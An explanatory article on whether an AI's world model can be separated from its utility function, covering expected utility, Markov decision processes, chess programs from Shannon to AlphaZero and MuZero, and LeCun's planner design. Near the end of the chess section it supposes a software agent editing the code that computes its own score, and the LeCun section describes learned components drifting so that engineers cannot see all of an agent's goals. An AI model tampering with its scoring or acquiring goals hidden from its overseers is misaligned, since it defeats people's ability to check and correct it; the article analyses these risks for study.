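# World models and utility functions: can an AI's knowledge be separated from its goals?

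## The two parts and how they produce a choice

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an idealised decision maker has two parts. A *world model* contains its knowledge and predicts what would follow from each available action. A *utility function* represents its goals by giving each possible result a number for how much the decision maker wants it. A *planner* is the procedure that combines the two to produce a choice.

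Philosophers, economists and engineers have worked with versions of this picture for about a century. It is less clear how well it fits current AI systems. Most of them get their abilities from training, and nobody labels the parts of a trained network in advance. If such a system nonetheless stores its knowledge and goals separately, engineers could in principle read or replace its goals without changing its knowledge. If the two are mixed, correcting the goals may also disturb the knowledge.

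### The expected-utility rule

An agent needs a world model so that it can predict the outcomes of the actions it could take, according to *World model*, an introductory entry on agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents). Predictions are seldom certain, so the model supplies probabilities: P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. The utility function assigns each outcome a number, U(o). The agent should choose the action a with the highest expected utility:

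EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

This is an average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

Suppose a doctor can give a patient one of two drugs. Drug A brings mild relief with probability 0.9, and drug B brings a cure with probability 0.5. Otherwise, nothing changes. The doctor assigns a utility of 40 to relief, 100 to a cure and 0 to no change. Drug B has the higher expected utility, 50 compared with 36 for drug A, but a small change to either the probabilities or the utilities can reverse the ranking.

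| Case | Drug A | Drug B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | B |
| Utility of relief rises to 70 | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | A |
| Chance of a cure falls to 0.3 | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | A |

The doctor could switch from B to A because of a change in what the doctor wants, such as a higher utility for relief, or in what the doctor believes, such as a lower chance of a cure. Either the utilities or the predictions can change while the other stays the same. A colleague who saw only the switch could not tell whether the doctor had come to care more about relief or had read a discouraging trial.

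Relief ranks between no change and a cure whether its utility is 40 or 70, yet the better drug differs, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough for choices under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with a walker who faces a 0.6 chance of rain. If getting wet is worth 0, staying dry with an umbrella 5 and staying dry without one 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4. If the three outcomes are worth 2, 4 and 8, leaving it at home is better, by 4.4 to 4. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, not on the scale or the zero point. Doubling every utility in the original drug case and adding 10 still leaves B ahead, by 110 to 82.

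P(o | a) needs careful interpretation because a world model used for choosing has to predict what an action would bring about, which can differ from what usually accompanies it. For example, if doctors reserve drug B for their sickest patients, the cure rate among people who took it will understate what it would do for an average patient. Philosophers disagree about how to formalize this. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. Causal decision theory starts from the probabilities of states outside the agent's control and works out what the act would lead to in each. The two theories usually recommend the same act, but they differ in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty according to a forecast of the agent's choice.

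*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm", which is the requirement that preferences follow expected utility. The norm determines which action is best, but an agent still needs a planner to find that action. When there are millions of possible action sequences, this search can take most of the computation.

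### The replacement test

A formula can have separate symbols for knowledge and goals even if the real system it describes doesn't have two separate parts. A stricter test is whether either part can be replaced without changing the other and the system still works. Given a new utility function, the agent should pursue the new outcomes as competently as it pursued the old ones. Given a new world model, it should pursue the old outcomes using the new knowledge. The doctor passes in both cases, since changing a utility from 40 to 70 doesn't require a new drug trial, and changing a probability from 0.5 to 0.3 doesn't require rethinking what a cure is worth.

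Replacing the world model is often harder than replacing the utility function. *Values*, another entry on agent foundations, points out that an agent's utilities have to refer to things in its world model. A change of model can therefore leave the utilities without meaning. For example, a better medical model might have no outcome "cure" and instead distinguish "long remission" from "complete eradication of the disease". The doctor's utility function assigns 100 to "cure" and has no entry for either new outcome. Somebody has to translate the old utilities into utilities for the new outcomes, and the old numbers do not determine how. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, after *ontology*, the set of things and properties in terms of which a model describes the world.

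The best model of the world can also depend on the agent's goals. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, under *Acting with Reasoning*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth call a control problem *separable* if an agent can first find the best model of the world and then use it to find the best action. They say that most control problems are not separable, because which model is best usually depends on what the agent will do with it.

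Whether a simplified model is good enough depends on the utilities. In the drug example, suppose drug B cures with probability 0.3, but the doctor remembers only the most likely result of each drug. The doctor's model is then "A brings relief, B does nothing". If a cure is worth 100, the simplification does no harm, because A is the better drug, with an expected utility of 36 against B's 30. If a cure is worth 200, B is better by 60 to 36, but the doctor still gives A. A doctor who kept the full probabilities would avoid this mistake, but no real agent can keep full probabilities about everything.

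Control engineering has a well-known case in which a two-stage design is provably optimal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this case as the separation principle, which applies when the system changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic. The best controller then uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the system's hidden state from noisy measurements, and acts as though the estimate were the truth. Changing the costs does not affect the filter, but changing either the costs or the dynamics affects the controller's settings, because they are calculated from both together. The theorem therefore separates estimation from control but does not fully separate knowledge from goals.

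### Choices over many steps

The doctor in the example chooses once. For agents that act repeatedly, the standard formalism is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The *transition function* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The transition function is the world model, and the sum of discounted rewards serves as the utility.

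The *value function* V(s) is the total future reward that the agent can expect from state s under a given way of acting. For the best way of acting it satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

This has the same form as the one-step rule, but the bracketed term replaces U(o). That term is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

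Now suppose the doctor repeats the treatment every month until it brings either relief, worth 70, or a cure, worth 100, and that γ is 0.9. On a single try, A was better, by 63 to 50. With repeated tries, always giving B is worth 50 now plus a 0.5 chance of facing the same situation next month, so V = 50 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 90.9. The same calculation for A gives 69.2. B is now better because after a failure the doctor can try again a month later. If the doctor is impatient enough (γ below about 0.49), A is better again.

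The figure of 90.9 for the state "ill, with both drugs available" combines the worth of a cure, the chance of getting one and the penalty for waiting. It does not measure how much anyone wants the patient to be ill. No one can recover the three components from the total alone. If the value fell to 81.1, the chance of a cure could have dropped to 0.3, or the worth of a cure to about 89. A value function therefore already mixes prediction with preference. The score a chess program gives a mid-game position is the same kind of number.

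### Model-based and model-free agents

A *model-based agent* chooses by consulting an explicit world model, which its designers supply or which it learns. In one common procedure that Zhu describes, the agent predicts the results of several candidate sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. When the task is to reach a goal, the planner can measure how far each predicted result is from the goal, while the prediction model doesn't refer to the goal at all. Engineers can then change the goal without changing the model. The model's training data can also omit the task, on the assumption that the environment responds to a given action in the same way whatever the task is.

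A *model-free agent* learns to act, or to estimate values, directly from experience, without an explicit world model. In Q-learning, for example, the agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every step, it moves the number for the action it took a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It never estimates a transition probability. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of notes on a standard AI textbook, states that such an agent can learn which action is best without learning exactly how the action changes the environment.

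The two designs behave differently under the replacement test. After enough patients in the original one-step drug problem, a model-free agent would hold values of roughly 36 for drug A and 50 for drug B. Suppose the utility of relief then rises to 70. A model-based agent multiplies 0.9 by 70, gets 63, and switches to A at once. The model-free agent has only the 36, which could equally have come from 0.9 × 40 or 0.45 × 80, so it can't use the new utility to recalculate the value. It must give drug A to more patients until the new rewards raise the value to 63. If it always gives the drug with the higher value, it will keep giving B, and its value for A will stay at 36.

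Experimenters run a version of this test on animals. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of Ensure, a nutritional drink. Before a test session, the researchers let each mouse drink for 45 minutes, using the flavour it had worked for on one day and a different flavour on another. They then counted lever presses while the lever delivered nothing, so the mice could not relearn the value of pressing during the test. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. They still knew what the lever did but wanted the drink less, and the two together changed their behaviour. Unlike this goal-directed behaviour, a habit persists whatever the outcome is currently worth. *Motivational control of habits*, a brain-imaging study, matches goal-directed action to model-based control and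 habit to the retrieval of stored action values.

Some designs are intermediate, such as the successor representation, which stores long-run predictions of future states separately from rewards. The term "model-free" describes what designers build into an agent, but training may produce more than that. Zhu notes that a policy may have to capture aspects of its environment implicitly to act well, even if nobody built a model into it.

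### Where the division comes from

The distinction between the two parts goes back to David Hume's account of reason and desire. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason discovers what causes what, but that the discovery moves nobody who is indifferent to both cause and effect. A merchant adds up accounts because the merchant wants to pay a debt, and the arithmetic only shows how much to pay. Hume therefore concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He also held that a passion is not a copy of anything and so cannot be true or false, and that, strictly speaking, only the judgement that accompanies it can be mistaken.

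Hume allowed that beliefs can end desires. Someone who wants a fruit because it seems delicious stops wanting it on learning that it isn't, and someone who wills an action only as a means to an end loses interest on learning that it won't work. In the vocabulary of Markov decision processes, desires that depend on beliefs in this way resemble values, while the desires that remain after every factual mistake is corrected resemble rewards.

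Frank Ramsey gave both halves numbers in 1926. He proposed to measure how strongly people believe things, and how much they want things, from the gambles they would accept. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern followed in 1944 with a theorem about preferences between lotteries, meaning prizes with stated probabilities. It has four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Its preferences do not run in circles.
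- For any lottery ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good.
- Mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it maximised expected utility, and its preferences determine its utility function except for the scale and the zero point. The lotteries specify the probabilities, so the theorem takes the predictions as given and derives only the utility function. Leonard Savage later derived both the probabilities and the utility function from preferences alone.

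AI textbooks turned the formula into a design called the *utility-based agent*, which keeps its model of the world separate from its utility function and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Hume's asymmetry still applies to the two parts. According to *Intelligent Agents*, making the model more accurate is almost always a good idea, whatever standard the agent's performance has to meet. Nothing comparable is true of the utility function, because an observation can show that a prediction was wrong but can't, on its own, show that a utility was wrong.

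There are four main views of how far the division extends beyond the formula. The first is that engineers should build the world model and the utility function separately. The second is that the division belongs to our description of an agent and need not match anything inside the agent. The third treats goals as a kind of prediction, so a single component might do both jobs. The fourth is that learning merges the parts, because a merged system needs less computation for each decision. Some of these views are compatible. For example, someone who expects training to merge the parts by default may want engineers to build them separately for that reason.

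## Chess, where the parts can be written down separately

Chess is one of the few serious tasks for which a programmer can write down both the world model and the utility function in full. The two stay separate as long as a program can search to the end of the game, which it can rarely do.

### The rules and the result

A transition function needs a definition of the state. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), lists what a chess position must record: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move (which affects *en passant* captures), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (after fifty, the game is a draw). Most of this information isn't visible on the board. Shannon left out draws by repetition for simplicity, but a record of earlier positions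 would cover them.

Under the rules of chess, a position and a legal move determine the next position. In the notation of Markov decision processes, P(s′ | s, a) is 1 for one position and 0 for all the others. The rules give these probabilities exactly, so nobody has to estimate them from data.

The utility function is even shorter: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It covers every finished game, and a program can compute it from the position, since checkmate means that a player's king is under attack and the player has no legal move.

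Shannon's design keeps the parts in separate subprograms. Eight handle the rules by making a move on the board or listing the available moves. Another evaluates positions, and a master program searches. With the first eight alone, the machine has a perfect world model but no goal, so it can only pick legal moves at random. Shannon played a few games against random play and usually won by checkmate within four or five moves.

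### Minimax search

The standard planner for chess is *minimax*, which works backwards from the end of the game. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and every reply ends the game. The table gives the results for White.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
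| C | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.67 |

Black moves last, so minimax gives each of White's moves the lowest number in its row. It then picks B, a certain draw, because B has the highest of these minimums. In a longer game, the program works backward to the current position, taking the minimum at Black's turns and the maximum at White's.

Move A would win against two of Black's three replies, but minimax assumes that Black will play the third. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal but not which one Black will choose, so minimax also needs a model of the opponent. It models Black as a player who wants exactly the opposite of what White wants and never makes a mistake. If White instead expected Black to reply at random, A would be the best move, with an average of 0.33, even though the rules and the utilities would be the same.

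The opponent model also depends on the utility function, because the program predicts Black's replies by reversing the sign of White's utilities. If the definition of winning changes, so do the predicted replies. This causes few problems in chess, where one side's win is the other's loss and the program can recalculate the replies automatically. But it means the rules alone are not a complete world model for a player facing an opponent.

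Minimax needs only a ranking of the results. Scoring them 10, 3 and 0 instead of +1, 0 and −1 would produce the same moves, because the program only checks which of two numbers is larger. The gaps between scores matter once the opponent model includes probabilities. Against a random opponent, raising the value of a draw from 0 to 0.5 would make B better than A. For a player who must win the last round to take the tournament, a draw is as bad as a loss. All three moves then have a minimum of −1, so minimax has no basis for choosing A, the only move that offers any chance of winning against a fallible opponent.

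### Why a queen is worth nine points

In principle, minimax could play perfect chess using only the rules and the three final scores. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

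A real program has to stop early and put a number on unfinished positions. Shannon proposed an *evaluation function* that adds up White's advantages over Black. If ΔQ stands for White's queens minus Black's, and the other terms work the same way, it is:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. D, S and I are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves available. Minimax then uses f(P) in place of the final results. In Shannon's example, White has three moves whose values after Black's best replies are +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first.

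Only the 200 for the king comes from the goal of the game. Shannon described it as an artificial way to include checkmate, and any number larger than the rest of the sum would do. The other weights are forecasts, so they can be wrong about a particular position in a way that a preference couldn't be. A player with an extra queen usually goes on to win, and the queen's nine points summarise how much it helps compared with a pawn. Shannon wrote that such principles are generalisations from many games, with "only … a kind of statistical validity", and that particular positions can probably contradict any of them.

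The program's behaviour fits this reading. It will give up its queen for checkmate whenever its search finds the mate, because the final result then replaces the estimate. The estimate can also be badly wrong. If White captures Black's queen in the middle of an exchange, White is nine points ahead until Black recaptures a move later. That lead is misleading as an estimate of the result, although a player whose goal was to have more queens than the opponent would have achieved it for that move. Shannon therefore wanted programs to apply f(P) only to quiet positions.

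Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, derived piece values by treating them as forecasts. They trained DeepMind's AlphaZero on ordinary chess and on nine variants, and had it play 10,000 fast games against itself in each. They then fitted a simple formula that predicts the result of a game from how many more of each type of piece one side has. Two of the variants are useful here because one changes only the scoring, making stalemate a win for the player who forces it, and the other changes only how pieces move, letting pawns step sideways.

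| Game | What changes | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | – | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate is a win | Utility function | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may move sideways | Transition function | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

All values are in pawns. Pawns that can move sideways are much stronger, so a queen is worth fewer of them (5.92), even though the players' goal is the same. The stalemate change has a smaller effect (8.96), which may arise because an extra pawn now wins some endgames that used to be draws. Tomašev and colleagues consider the values under the stalemate change similar to the classical ones and warn against treating any of the estimates as a gold standard, so the 8.96 is weaker evidence than the 5.92. Still, a piece's value depends on both the rules and the scoring, just as the value of an illness to the doctor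 depended on both the drugs and the worth of a cure.

### AlphaZero's learned forecasts

For decades the strongest programs used longer versions of Shannon's formula, and human experts chose the features and tuned many of the weights. AlphaZero replaced the formula with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this network takes a position s and returns p, a probability for each move, and v, the expected result of the game on a scale from −1 to +1.

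The designers still supply the rules. During its search, AlphaZero uses them to work out the position after each move, detect when a game has ended and score the result. The search method is Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has seldom tried, and averages the resulting evaluations instead of taking minimums and maximums.

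The network starts with random weights and learns from games the program plays against itself. After each game, training moves v towards the actual result z, and p towards π, the proportions in which the search tried each move. The quantity that training minimises is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion program of the older type. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which is a rough indication of how much searching a good forecast saves.

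The forecast v still mixes prediction with preference. A value of 0 could describe a dead draw or a wild position that either side is equally likely to win. If draws became as bad as losses, the dead draw should fall to −1 and the wild position should stay at 0, but v is the same for both. Separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss would help, since a programmer could assign new utilities to each outcome. But those probabilities would still describe games between players pursuing the old goal, and two players who both needed to win would take more risks and draw less often.

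The move probabilities p depend on the goal too, because they summarise which moves the search favoured, and the search favoured moves that tended to win. They may also contain some knowledge of what follows from a move, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

### Changing the goal: losing chess

Losing chess is a good test of whether knowledge can be separated from goals. Each player tries to lose all their pieces or to run out of legal moves. A player who can capture must do so, since otherwise players could refuse every piece their opponent offered. The king is an ordinary piece, so there is no check or checkmate.

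A programmer could adapt most of Shannon's design in an afternoon. The pieces move much as before. The subprogram that lists all legal moves has to stop testing for check and, when a capture is available, list only captures. Replacing the final scoring takes a few lines. The master program can stay as it is, because it searches for high scores regardless of what they measure.

The evaluation function is the hard part. Reversing the signs, so that a queen counts −9, is not enough, because how much of a burden a queen is depends on how often it will be forced to capture in play under the new rules. The opening moves show how little carries over. In ordinary chess, 1.e4 and 1.d4 are the most popular first moves, but in losing chess both lose by force, through simple runs of compulsory captures. A computer search established in 2016 that 1.e3 wins by force. Ordinary programs rate 1.e3 as modest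 but playable, so neither their ratings nor the reverse of those ratings would single out the winning move.

AlphaZero's designers could likewise edit the rules and the scoring and keep the search and the training method, but they would need to train the network again. This is because the old p would steer the search towards moves that win ordinary games, and the old v would assign high values to the resulting positions.

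No one in these studies tried an ordinary chess network on losing chess, so the evidence for this is indirect. According to Aske Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), a book on reinforcement learning in games, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. But Go also has a different board and pieces, so the failure reveals little about the effect of changing only the goal. The study by Tomašev and colleagues is more relevant because one of its variants changes only the scoring of stalemate. However, they trained AlphaZero from scratch for every variant and did not check how well the classical network would have played that one. It might have played quite well, since the two networks' opening preferences were much closer to each other than to those of the sideways-pawn network, and Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who worked on the study, saw little effect from the stalemate change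 before the endgame.

How much of a learned evaluation can be reused therefore depends on how much the new goal differs from the old one. A small change in scoring may leave most of it usable. The rules can be reused whatever the new goal is. A program with unlimited computing power would need no evaluation function, so it would pass the replacement test outright.

### MuZero, which learns its own model

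AlphaZero's world model stays separate because its designers wrote it by hand. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented a successor, MuZero, which doesn't get the rules for its search. It learns three functions instead:

- The representation function h turns past observations, such as recent board positions, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
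- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns an immediate reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

MuZero applies g repeatedly to search through imagined sequences of moves without a simulator. The environment supplies the legal moves for the current position. Deeper in the search, nothing rules out illegal moves or stops play when the game is over, so the network has to learn to handle both.

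To train the functions, MuZero runs its model through five consecutive moves from a game it has already played. At each step, the reward loss measures the gap between the predicted reward and the recorded one. The value loss compares the predicted value with the game's final result. Atari games are much longer, so there the target is the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest. The policy loss compares the predicted move probabilities with the fraction of the time the search tried each move during the original game. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce the sum of these losses.

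MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record across 57 Atari games.

MuZero also separates the transition function from the reward function less clearly than AlphaZero does. Reinforcement learning researchers often use the word "model" for both functions together, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. This does no harm if the two are separate pieces of code, but in MuZero a single function produces both the next hidden state and the reward. The hidden state serves only to predict rewards, values and policies. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require it to match the real state of the game, or to hold enough information to reconstruct the board.

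This makes losing chess a harder problem for MuZero than for AlphaZero. A programmer can write a new rule to score the actual positions that AlphaZero's search reaches, but MuZero's search reaches arrays of numbers with no labelled pieces to count. Somebody could train another network to extract the piece counts from those arrays, but they may not contain all the necessary information if MuZero was trained on ordinary chess.

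### Getting only the values right

The idea behind a model like MuZero's is *value equivalence*: a model need not be right about everything, as long as planning with it gives the right values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define this using the Bellman operator, which is one step of the value calculation. For a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states,

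T_π v(s) = E[r + γ · v(s′)]

where the expectation is over the actions π might take and the states that might follow. A model is value equivalent, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if it gives the same answer as the real environment for every π in Π and every v in V. Adding policies and functions to the sets makes the test harder. If V contains every possible function and Π every possible policy, only a perfect model passes.

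*Proper* value equivalence is a looser condition, which requires only that each policy in Π have the same value function in the model as in reality. Many models can satisfy this even when Π contains every policy, and planning with any of them still produces an optimal policy. Such a model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect values, like the background of an image.

Whether a detail affects values depends on the reward function. Suppose a model of chess merges all drawn final positions into a single state called "draw". Under the normal rules this loses nothing, because every draw scores 0, and the model is properly value equivalent for every policy. If stalemate counted as a win, some of the merged positions should score +1 and others 0, but the model has no record of which is which. The change in utility function would make the model inadequate, even though the pieces move as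 they did before.

Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training loss also reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. But their guarantee of optimal planning requires a model that gives the correct value for every deterministic policy. If the model is wrong about even one, and that one is the only optimal policy, planning can go wrong. MuZero learns from the games it has played, which cover a small fraction of the possible policies.

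In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters. They separately trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards that the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions produced.

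For the agent's own policy, predictions one or two steps ahead were nearly perfect, but the errors grew steadily as the model predicted further ahead, even within the 5 or 10 steps it had been trained on. The researchers also tested every sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole). The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner with such a model may fail to recognise a better policy even if its search finds one.

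Next, He and colleagues ran the search without the learned move probabilities to guide it. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model. The search worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the move probabilities helped, partly because they kept the search among actions the agent often took, where the model was more accurate. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies.

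These are small, deterministic tasks, and the results in Go look better for MuZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it did about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator. But the learned move probabilities guided MuZero's search there too. Search without that guidance is the worry for a new goal, because a new goal calls for actions that the old policy seldom took, and the model is least reliable about those actions.

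### What chess has and most domains lack

Rawat notes that the successes of reinforcement learning depend on accurate simulators, which are easy to build for board games. An accurate simulator is only part of what allows knowledge and goals to be separated cleanly in chess. The separation depends on five conditions, and a doctor's choice of treatment meets none of them fully.

- The states are known. Shannon could list everything a position has to record. No one has a complete list of the facts about a patient that affect recovery, and two doctors may reasonably describe the same patient in different terms.
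- The dynamics are known. The rules give the exact result of every move, including moves nobody has ever played. A drug's effects have to come from trials, and a model that learns from data will tend to be weakest where the data are thin, as MuZero's was. Even chess meets this condition only up to the opponent's choice of reply.
- The player observes the whole state. Both players see the board and know all the earlier moves. In Kriegspiel, a variant in which the players cannot see each other's pieces, the rules are still exact, but a player has to estimate where the enemy pieces are before using them. Doctors are nearly always in this position.
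- The goal uses the model's own terms. Checkmate is a property of a position, so a program can test for it with the same code that generates moves. "The patient is better off" is not a reading on any instrument, and a utility function that uses blood pressure instead may be stating the goal in the wrong terms.
- The agent is outside the board. No chess move can damage the computer that runs the program, rewrite its evaluation function or alter the rule that decides who has won. The chess clock is a small exception, because time spent thinking can lose the game. A doctor gets tired, and patients change what they report according to how the doctor treats them. A software agent with access to its own files could go further and edit the code that calculates its score.

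## The case for building the two parts separately

A machine that works in a kitchen or a hospital has to learn its world model from data, because nobody can write down the rules of such places as Shannon wrote down the rules of chess. But it does not have to learn its goals that way. Some researchers want engineers to train the world model by itself and put the goals in another component, or leave them out.

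One expected advantage is reuse. A robot that has learned how cups slide and tip could use that knowledge both to clear a table and to lay one, and only its goal would need to change. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this case in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He pointed out that a self-driving system may need thousands of reinforcement learning trials to discover that taking a bend too fast is dangerous, while a person who understands skidding can work that out without trying it.

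Engineers can also check a separate world model against observations, which they cannot do with goals, and they have more information to train it with. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) write that predicting hidden parts of the input gives millions of bits of information per sample, while human labels give 10 to 10,000 bits and rewards give a few bits on some samples.

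Finally, a planner that predicts results before acting produces a plan that an engineer or another program could examine, and reject if the predicted results include a collision. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can read the predictions. Many learned models, like MuZero's, predict arrays of numbers that nobody can read directly.

### LeCun's planner

LeCun's proposed agent has a perception module, which estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory. Most of the work falls to four other components:

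- The **world model** takes a state and an action and predicts the next state.
- The **intrinsic cost** gives each state a number for how bad it is. For a robot, this might cover overloaded joints, dangerous heat and a low battery. LeCun would also include drives such as curiosity and an aversion to human pain. A cost is a utility with the sign reversed, so lower is better.
- The **critic** is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost.
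- The **actor** proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost.

The total cost of a state s is the sum of the intrinsic cost and the critic's estimate, each of which has several weighted terms:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can make the agent's behaviour drift. Any mistake in the intrinsic cost would then be permanent too. Immutability also would not fully prevent drift, because another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v for each task. Engineers would have to train the configurator, and if it learned to set the weight on human pain to zero, the fixed term for pain would have no effect.

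To choose an action, the agent uses a version of the usual replanning procedure of model-based agents, which control engineers call model-predictive control:

1. Perception turns the sensor readings x into a state, s[0] = Enc(x).
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1], …, a[T].
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one at a time: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states.
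5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it finds a cheap one.
6. The agent carries out the first action or two, observes the result and starts again.

In step 5, the actor can calculate how the total cost would change if it altered each action slightly, then adjust all the actions at once to lower it. This works because the world model and the cost are both differentiable, meaning small changes in their inputs produce small, calculable changes in their outputs. Where costs jump suddenly, the actor can use other kinds of search.

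Suppose a robot's gripper is three squares to the left of a cup, and a hot pan is on the square just before the cup. The penalty for each step is the number of squares the gripper still has to travel, plus 10 if it touches a hot pan. The planner searches five steps ahead and, for simplicity, has no critic.

| Plan | Cost of each step | Total | Total if the pan is cold | Total if touching a hot pan costs 5 |
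|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the pan | 2, 11, 0, 0, 0 | 13 | 3 | 8 |
| Around the pan | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay still | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The planner sends the gripper around the hot pan. It would send the gripper straight across if the perception system classified the pan as cold, or if the engineers halved the penalty for touching a hot pan. Each change affects only one of the two parts, so this much of the design passes the replacement test.

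### The trainable critic

The critic makes the design less clean. Predicting many steps ahead is slow, and the critic's main purpose is to estimate long-term results with less use of the world model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary published four months before the position paper, listed the critic's training among the details still to be settled. The position paper gives a simple method. The memory stores states along with their times and intrinsic costs, and training adjusts the critic to reduce

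(IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ))²

The critic takes a state as input and predicts the intrinsic cost a while later. That makes it a value function with the sign reversed, and it mixes prediction with preference for the same reason a value function does.

For example, a robot's intrinsic cost might rise as its battery runs down. If the charger is in the hall, the robot may learn that its battery is usually full soon after it goes there, and the critic then gives the hall a low cost. That cost becomes wrong if somebody moves the charger to the kitchen, which changes the facts, or if the engineers decide that a flat battery doesn't matter, which changes the goal. Correcting the world model or the intrinsic cost does not correct the critic, so the robot may keep going to the hall.

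LeCun's agent is still better placed than a model-free one to adapt to a change of goal. Its memory holds states, including those that the world model imagined during planning. The agent could compute new intrinsic costs for those states and retrain the critic without taking any new actions or relearning how the world works.

A harder problem is that the critic can acquire goals that the intrinsic cost never contained. LeCun suggests that an agent could watch experts, infer their goals and store those goals in the critic. Dawid and LeCun likewise attribute changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. The planner adds the two costs, so it responds to an inferred goal just as it does to a built-in one. An engineer who read only the intrinsic cost would not know all of the agent's goals.

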